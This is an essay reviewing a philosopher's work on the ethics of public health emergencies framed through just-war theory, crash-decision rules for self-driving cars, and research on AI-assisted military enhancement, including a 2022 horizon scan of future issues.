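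One problem with the war metaphor is that a war needs an enemy, and in an epidemic infected people are the most likely to be treated as one. Earlier "wars" on social problems went wrong in a similar way. *Health in a Post-COVID World* (2023) gives the example of Lyndon Johnson, who launched wars on poverty and crime at the same time. Programmes meant to help poor, largely African American communities overlapped with heavier policing of the same neighbourhoods.

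Evans devotes his longest chapter to an alternative, which he calls an impersonal account of disease. An infected person is both a victim of the disease and a vector who may pass it on. The account locates the threat in the disease rather than the person. This affects what the state may do, because a patient has not attacked anybody and keeps all the rights of a healthy person.

### Starting from rights

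According to Evans, just war theory, properly understood, begins with pacifism. The theorist first assumes that people have a right not to be killed, and only then asks whether killing is permissible under limited conditions. Evans wants health security to work the same way. Officials should begin by treating human rights as sacrosanct and then ask when, if ever, other concerns may prevail, with the burden of proof on whoever wants an exception.

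He also discusses contingent pacifism, whose adherents accept that a just war is possible in principle but doubt that actual wars meet the conditions. Someone who took the equivalent position in public health would accept that emergency powers can be justified but expect many real uses of them to be unjustified.

A state also needs a basis for its authority over health, because its citizens disagree deeply about how to live. Evans looks for one in what he calls a minimal morality, presumably a small set of commitments that people with very different values can share. This would help explain why he puts rights first, since a fuller account of the good life, one that ranks health above religious worship or family visits, would be hard to impose on people who rank them differently.

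His conditions then follow the course of a war.

| Stage | Question about war | Question about public health |
|---|---|---|
| Before | Is there a just cause, and is war proportionate to it? | Is there a just cause for declaring an emergency, and is the declaration proportionate? |
| Short of war | Would limited force do? | Would measures short of an emergency do? |
| During | What may the two sides do to people? | How far may officials limit liberty, and what may they ask of health workers? |
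| After | What do the parties owe each other? | When must the emergency end, who is accountable, and what needs repair? |

Evans distinguishes interference from domination when discussing measures that limit liberty, such as social distancing. Interference means stopping people from doing something. Domination, as political philosophers use the word, means having the power to interfere with people at will, even if one never uses it. A law that closes a shop for two weeks interferes with the shopkeeper. An official who could close the shop at any time and for any reason would dominate the shopkeeper even while the shop stayed open.

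A chapter on health workers covers who counts as essential and whether they have a duty to treat patients despite the risk to themselves. In an epilogue on emergency innovation, Evans discusses "moonshots" and "Manhattan Projects" and offers a "Kalashnikov model", evidently named after the rifle, which is famous for being cheap, sturdy and easy to make. That would fit his earlier argument that a vaccine does no good until someone has manufactured and delivered it.

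### A quarantine order

Suppose that during an Ebola epidemic abroad, an American state wants to declare an emergency and confine every returning health worker for 21 days, about the longest that symptoms take to appear. Evans's remarks on Ebola in 2014 contain most of what one needs to judge this plan.

The state may have a just cause, because Ebola could kill its residents. Public fear of Ebola would not be enough. The real danger is small if only a few people are returning and hospitals are ready for them.

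Proportionality is harder to satisfy because each worker loses three weeks of freedom, and others may decide not to volunteer, which would prolong the epidemic at its source and put everyone at greater risk. Evans made a related point at the start of the COVID-19 epidemic, warning that quarantines and misinformation could make it worse, according to the University of Massachusetts' *The ethics of epidemics*.

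The order clearly fails because a less restrictive measure would protect the public almost as well as confinement. Returning workers could check their temperature every day and isolate at the first symptom, since they cannot infect anyone before then. The state could arrange this without an emergency.

COVID-19 is different because people can spread it before they feel ill. If each patient with such a disease infected two others, one before symptoms began and one after, isolating every patient at the first symptom would at best reduce the average from two to one. The outbreak would stop growing but would not shrink. To shrink it, officials would have to quarantine exposed people before anyone knew whether they were infected, which makes the case for the same quarantine order much stronger.

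Confinement would still have to avoid domination. Officials should give their reasons, set an end date and let people appeal to a court, so that nobody can hold them at will. *COVID-19 and Global Health Security* explains that, by the usual standards of public health ethics, confinement must also be safe and humane and include basic necessities. Once the danger has passed, the state would have to release everyone. On a natural reading of Evans's interest in reparation, it would also have to consider compensating those who lost wages.

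These conditions give less guidance when a stricter measure would save more lives. *Ethics of Selective Restriction of Liberty in a Pandemic* (Savulescu, 2023) raises this problem for the common rule that officials should use the least restrictive alternative. Suppose that quarantine at home prevents 80% of onward infections and quarantine in a guarded hotel prevents 95%. Home quarantine is less restrictive, but it isn't a true alternative because it is also less effective. Starting from rights doesn't settle which measure to use, because the people whom the hotel would save have rights too. Someone still has to decide how much liberty a life is worth, and judging whether a measure is proportionate mostly means making that decision.

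### The parallel with war

Evans rejects the metaphor of war for epidemics but still judges them by the ethics of war. His defence against a charge of inconsistency depends on adopting the restraints on war without the powers, which must be justified case by case. A president who declares war on a virus is usually asking for those powers and for wartime obedience.

This is a good answer, although it relies on a particular reading of just war theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia presents pacifism as the main challenge to the theory, whereas Evans makes pacifism its starting point. The philosophers whom Parry calls revisionists partly share his approach, since they analyse war mainly through the rights and liabilities of individuals. Jeff McMahan, a leading revisionist, wrote the first essay in the 2013 handbook. Someone who thinks that war has different rules from ordinary life has less reason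 to accept Evans's version.

Revisionists often justify killing in war by arguing that an unjust attacker has lost the right not to be attacked. The patient in Evans's impersonal account has lost no rights, so quarantine looks more like harm to a bystander. That suggests a stricter standard for quarantine than for fighting an aggressor, but two weeks at home is a far smaller harm than death, which suggests a looser one. Officials cannot tell from the comparison with war alone which consideration should prevail.

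Rainey and Giubilini reach similar conclusions without relying on the ethics of war. In *Return to Status Quo Ante*, they use John Stuart Mill's liberal principles to defend lockdowns as a way of protecting liberty, and they want emergency measures to be reversible. They also draw on existing principles of public health ethics.

The parallel mainly helps Evans separate the decision to declare an emergency from decisions about what to do during it. A government that was right to declare an emergency still needs a separate justification for a curfew, just as a just cause for war does not excuse bombing a hospital. Officials who treat the declaration as permission for everything that follows make a mistake that just war theorists have long warned against. The distinction is useful even if one thinks, as Parry did of some essays in the handbook, that a list of principles leaves the hardest questions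 open.

Evans's own language makes the defence easier to miss. He titles the book *War on All Fronts* and one chapter "Drawing up the Troops: Waging War on Disease". A philosopher will notice the irony, but a health official who only skims the contents may pick up the war metaphor that he wants to abolish.

The parallel between war and a public health emergency is weakest at the end. Many wars end with a surrender or a treaty, but no agreement can end an epidemic, and a virus may circulate for years after most people have stopped worrying about it. Someone has to decide when the remaining danger no longer justifies special powers, and the officials who hold those powers have a reason to delay. The shortest chapter in *War on All Fronts*, at ten pages, is the one on peace, which covers ending an emergency and international accountability for COVID-19.

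## Work on self-driving cars and AI-enhanced soldiers

Evans's book on epidemics is largely about how much officials may ask of some people to protect others. Engineers who write software for self-driving cars face a similar question, and they have to answer it before they know who will be on the road. From 2017, Evans led a project on how they should answer it.

Philosophers often begin with the trolley problem, in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. They change the details to try to work out when it is permissible to harm one person to save several.

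The project started from a version of the trolley problem. Its summary on CPS-VO describes a car that cannot avoid a crash and has to hit either a crowded bus or a lone motorcyclist. According to UMass Lowell, Evans gave a 2020 talk called "Why the Trolley Problem is the Right Answer to All the Wrong Questions", so he evidently came to think such cases are a poor guide. A trolley case has two options with certain outcomes, while a car may have many options and its software can only estimate their outcomes.

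### Deciding before the crash

Drivers in a crash act on instinct, and Evans thinks people don't blame them for what they couldn't control. In *Everything about cars is changing*, Brennen (2018) quotes him as saying that self-driving cars are different because their makers do have control, and must program in what happens "when there's no time to think".

Evans pointed out to Webster in 2017 that a self-driving car programmed to minimise deaths would run you off the road if you were alone in it and the other car had two people in it. Few people would want to buy such a car. If self-driving cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, a rule that puts buyers off could cause more deaths than it prevents.

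Evans suggested, only as a starting point, that a car could first discard every option that would harm its passenger, then choose whichever remaining option does the least harm to others. Taken literally, this rule would let a car hit a school bus to spare its passenger a sprained wrist. Webster notes that most people would accept a minor injury to save 20 or 30 children from serious ones. The hard part is deciding how much more weight a car may give to its passenger's safety than to everyone else's.

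Evans was the last of ten authors on *Modelling Ethical Algorithms in Autonomous Vehicles Using Crash Data* (Robinson, Sun and colleagues, 2022), which took up this problem. In what they call the Data-Theories Method, the researchers used crash data to model three scenarios in which a self-driving car is exposed to risk, and worked out what the car could do in each. They then asked what it should do according to different philosophical views of partiality, meaning how far one may favour one's own interests.

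An example Evans gave in Metro US's *How a philosophy professor is tackling the ethical questions of self-driving cars* helps show how such a method could work. Something heavy falls off a truck in front of a self-driving car. The car can brake in time, but a human driver who is tailgating will then hit it from behind. If the car brakes more slowly, the tailgater can stop too, but the car is more likely to hit the object. The figures below are invented.

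| Braking | Passenger's risk of serious injury | Tailgater's risk | Sum if both count equally | Sum if the passenger counts three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 2% | 6% | 8 | 12 |
| Gentle | 5% | 1% | 6 | 16 |
| In between | 2.5% | 2% | 4.5 | 9.5 |

If the car could only brake hard or gently, an impartial person would choose gentle braking, while someone who counts the passenger as three people would choose hard braking. Both would choose the third option if it were available.

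Robinson and colleagues conclude that ethical theories often conflict, but that fuller knowledge of the options and their consequences can reduce the conflict and reveal compromises. They also conclude that copying the most ethical human driver would not be enough, because a self-driving car may have options that a person lacks. In Evans's example, a person might not react fast enough to have any choice about how to brake. Their last conclusion, which bears most directly on the trolley problem, is that people asked about a thought experiment may express preferences that they wouldn't hold if they knew the real risks.

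This is a useful way to narrow a moral disagreement, though Robinson and colleagues offer only a proof of principle. Most crash data come from cars driven by people, and may be a poor guide to crashes in which a computer has already braked. Data also cannot settle how much moral weight to give the passenger. The impartial person and the partial one would still disagree without the third row of the table.

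The project also aimed to model how each rule would affect traffic and public health as self-driving cars became more common. Evans told Metro US that his team would estimate how many extra deaths to expect from a car programmed to disregard the tailgater's safety. Yuanchang Xie, the project's transport engineer, ran traffic simulations and looked for a balance between safety and efficiency, since very cautious cars would slow everyone down.

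### Who gains from self-driving cars

Evans expected drivers that can't get drunk or tired to bring large benefits in the long run. But in 2018 he rejected the argument, which he attributed to Elon Musk among others, that self-driving cars were already an improvement. The death rate on American roads was 1.18 per 100 million miles. Self-driving cars had covered about 20 million miles, and Brennen counted three deaths, which would make 15 per 100 million.

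That comparison was weaker than it looks, because two of the three deaths involved Teslas on Autopilot, a system that assists a human driver. Without them the rate falls to 5 per 100 million miles, and it is based on a single death, which is too few for a reliable rate. Evans was right that nobody had shown the cars to be safer, but there was too little data to show that they were more dangerous either. Driverless taxis have since covered many times that distance, so the figures are of little use now.

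Even if self-driving cars save lives overall, they may not protect everyone equally. Evans gave several talks on distributive justice, the question of how a society should share benefits and burdens. One was at a 2019 workshop in Prague, listed in CEVAST's *Autonomous Vehicle Ethics*. He also wrote the opening chapter, on the distribution of risk, of an Oxford volume with the same main title. The volume covers the distribution of mobility, congestion and pollution as well.

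Evans and Webster discussed a "pay-to-play" model, suggested by at least one economist, in which a more expensive car would do more to protect its owner. Evans thought this violated basic principles of fairness because most people couldn't afford the better protection. He also thought it reflected a common belief that people have a right to be saved by their own cars, and perhaps to be saved first.

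The same objection applies, less obviously, to any car that favours its passenger. Some of the risk the passenger avoids would fall on pedestrians and motorcyclists, including people who could never afford the car. A rule that seems reasonable for one emergency could shift risk from richer people to poorer ones once millions of cars follow it. Evans did not assume that everyone would own a self-driving car, though. When people asked him whether such cars would end car ownership, he answered that public transport had already done so in many countries.

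### Experiments on soldiers

Soldiers may find it harder to turn down a device that the army wants to test than consumers do to avoid buying a self-driving car they distrust.

Evans wrote about the military uses of brain science in *The Ethics of Neuroscience and National Security* (Routledge, 2021). Hereth and colleagues, including Evans, later cited the book when they warned that research on AI and human enhancement is vulnerable to hype.

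Most writers on enhanced soldiers discuss devices that are ready for use. In *The ethics of AI-assisted warfighter enhancement research and experimentation* (2022), Moreno, Gross and colleagues, with Evans as last author, call their paper a "prequel" to that debate because researchers must first test the devices on people. The US Air Force paid for the work.

Their main example is the brain-computer interface, which records brain signals and turns them into commands for a machine. Some interfaces use electrodes on the scalp, while others require surgery. AI can help interpret the signals and can adjust the device during use. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, hopes these interfaces will help people keep up with conflicts that would otherwise move too fast for them.

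Cathy Hutchinson, who had suffered a brainstem stroke, used a brain implant in a trial to move a robotic arm and drink a bottle of coffee. A patient like her may have good reason to accept the risks of brain surgery, but a healthy soldier has no lost function to regain. Moreno and colleagues cite one estimate that puts the rate of surgical complications at 20–40% and the rate of hardware complications at 24–50%.

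DARPA concluded that able-bodied troops need devices that don't require surgery. Moreno and colleagues think this skips a step, because researchers should first ask whether an implant is necessary, meaning that nothing else would achieve the same result with fewer drawbacks. Researchers have no reason to test an unnecessary implant on anyone, but they shouldn't assume that the risk of surgery rules out a necessary one.

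A 2020 study by the RAND Corporation shows how easily people confuse necessity with usefulness. RAND asked military and technical specialists which uses of brain-computer interfaces would help in tasks such as clearing a building of insurgents, but did not ask them to compare the interfaces with existing equipment. Moreno and colleagues also doubt that these tasks are typical of modern war. An army fighting insurgents may gain more from soldiers who speak the local language, and a device worn outside the body might help them learn it.

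Evans had made a similar complaint about bird flu research in 2018, arguing that officials should compare a dangerous experiment with other ways of reaching the same goal. The comparison may be even harder to enforce here, because Moreno and colleagues want military analysts to help prepare the studies, and those analysts may work for the institution that wants the device.

The benefits are also unusual because an enhancement, though it might help a soldier survive, is mainly meant to help the army win. Moreno and colleagues compare this to herd immunity. One person's vaccination makes little difference to anyone else, but widespread vaccination protects most people, and enhanced soldiers might likewise protect each other from defeat. They conclude that military benefits alone can sometimes justify the medical risk.

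This is the weakest part of the argument, because nobody can run a trial to find out whether an implant prevents a defeat, whereas epidemiologists can measure how far a vaccine reduces infections. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with Evans's work from 2015, which applied the Nuremberg Code to research on dangerous pathogens. The Code requires humanitarian benefits to offset the risk, and faster target selection is a humanitarian benefit only if the army is choosing its targets in a just war.

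Moreno and colleagues are more persuasive on what researchers should tell their subjects. A 2019 US Army consent form for a study of anti-fatigue drugs mentioned only contributions to medical knowledge and to research on possible military uses. A soldier can't weigh personal risks against a military benefit that nobody has described. The risks may be unclear too, because an interface might affect memory or personality, and one that uses AI may change its behaviour during the trial.

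Even a well-informed soldier may not feel free to refuse, since they might worry about offending a superior or letting down their peers. US rules therefore keep superior officers out of recruitment and require an independent monitor, and British military officials appoint an independent medical officer. Moreno and colleagues support such protections but object to classing soldiers with children or prisoners. Soldiers are competent adults who already accept risks for their country, and a ban would take this decision away from them.

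### The 2025 horizon scan

Evans helped with two horizon scans of future issues in bioengineering, one in 2017 that identified 20 emerging issues and one in 2020 that had 39 authors. He later worked with Hereth and colleagues on a scan of ethical problems that might arise when armed forces use AI to raise soldiers' performance above the normal human range.

The 33 participants came from eight countries. They proposed issues, and the organisers merged duplicates to leave 62. Each participant then anonymously gave every issue a different score from 0 to 1,000, according to how plausible, new and important it was. To adjust for generous and harsh scorers, the organisers measured how far each score was above or below the participant's average, relative to the spread of that participant's scores. If two participants' scores had the same spread, a 500 from one who averaged 300 would count for more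 than an 800 from one who averaged 700.

Twenty of the participants met in Boston on 17 and 18 June 2022 to discuss a shortlist. Hereth and colleagues give its length as 20 issues in one place and 12 in another. At least two "cynics" had researched each issue beforehand, and nobody served as a cynic for their own proposal. After the discussion, everyone scored the issues again, still anonymously. The final 12 fall into three periods.

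| Expected to matter most | Issues |
|---|---|
| Within 5 years | AI in military decisions; training people to work with AI; brain-controlled prosthetic limbs and personal identity |
| In 5–10 years | AI in selecting personnel; coercion and consent; AI in war games; protection of non-combatants; brain enhancement before and after deployment |
| After 10 years | Hacking of brain-computer interfaces; loss of enhanced senses after service; AI-assisted monitoring and alteration of brain activity; direct links between brains |

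Hereth and colleagues illustrate the issue of training with an AI system that gives a soldier an estimate of a "59% chance of attack". They ask whether that is any better than a coin toss, and whether it is certain enough to justify lethal force.

If the system is well calibrated, about 59 of every 100 such warnings come before a real attack. A soldier who took cover each time would do so needlessly 41 times, with little harm, but one who opened fire each time would shoot at 41 groups of people who were not about to attack. The same warning can therefore justify taking cover but not opening fire, and soldiers need to learn this before they receive one.

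The soldier also needs to know how far to trust the system's forecast. Hereth and colleagues think an infantry soldier can use such a system without understanding how it reaches its answer. But people tend to lose faith in a forecast for the wrong reasons. An event with a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so one occurrence doesn't prove the forecast wrong. Only a long record of past warnings could show that the forecasts are unreliable, ideally from conditions like those the soldier is facing, and in a new war that record may not exist.

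Soldiers may face pressure to consent beyond what the 2022 paper describes. Suppose seven members of an eight-person squad accept an implant that sharpens their awareness of danger. Nobody orders the eighth to have one, but soldiers depend on each other for covering fire, and the others may see a soldier who refuses as disloyal or badly prepared. The soldier could also lose a promotion or a good assignment by refusing. A rule that keeps officers out of recruitment would not prevent pressure from the rest of the squad.

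An army could end this pressure by making the implant compulsory, but then nobody would be consenting at all. Hereth and colleagues find the case for compulsion strongest for treatments that might prevent post-traumatic stress. They worry that if these are optional, an army might give less help to traumatised veterans who had declined them. Soldiers who have grown used to an artificial sense may also have to give it up for security reasons when they leave service, and may experience the loss as a disability.

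Most participants had arrived assuming that AI would advise people and that a person would always make the decision, but by the end some accepted that AI might decide alone in areas such as logistics. Hereth and colleagues also foresaw that speed could justify removing people from some combat decisions, such as how to stop a hypersonic missile. The same could happen with decisions to attack. If AI helped an army strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, the army would hit one about every minute and a half, leaving little time for human judgement unless many people shared the work.

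The scan is more useful as a list of questions than as a forecast. Twenty-six of the 33 participants came from the humanities and social sciences, so relatively few could judge from their own research how soon a device might work. Only nine were women, five of whom attended the workshop. The organisers wanted a more even balance, but 70% of the men they approached accepted, compared with 45% of the others. The eight countries represented did not include China or Russia, whose armed forces may have different views on consent.

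Timing is another weakness. Hereth and colleagues published the results in December 2025, three and a half years after the workshop, which took place five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the periods run from 2022, the first ends in 2027. Some participants pointed out at the time that armed forces and companies were already using AI to select people, but the group placed this issue 5–10 years away.

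### AI in general

Evans and his co-authors discuss the larger dangers of AI only briefly in this work. In September 2022, Moreno and colleagues mentioned the dispute over whether AI will reach human-level intelligence or become a "superintelligence" that threatens civilisation, but set it aside as irrelevant to their subject. They added that AI might never reach its most ambitious and dangerous milestones, because nobody had yet reproduced human tacit judgement in a machine. AI has since become far more capable.

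These papers and interviews concern particular uses of AI. The horizon scan's organisers asked participants to avoid topics as broad as artificial general intelligence, though the group thought that progress towards it would partly determine when some military devices matured. The closest the papers and interviews come to AI-aided biology is a general warning in the scan that rules written for one technology may fail when people combine it with another. Hereth and colleagues cite Evans's 2019 article on scientific reviews for the biological weapons treaty in support.
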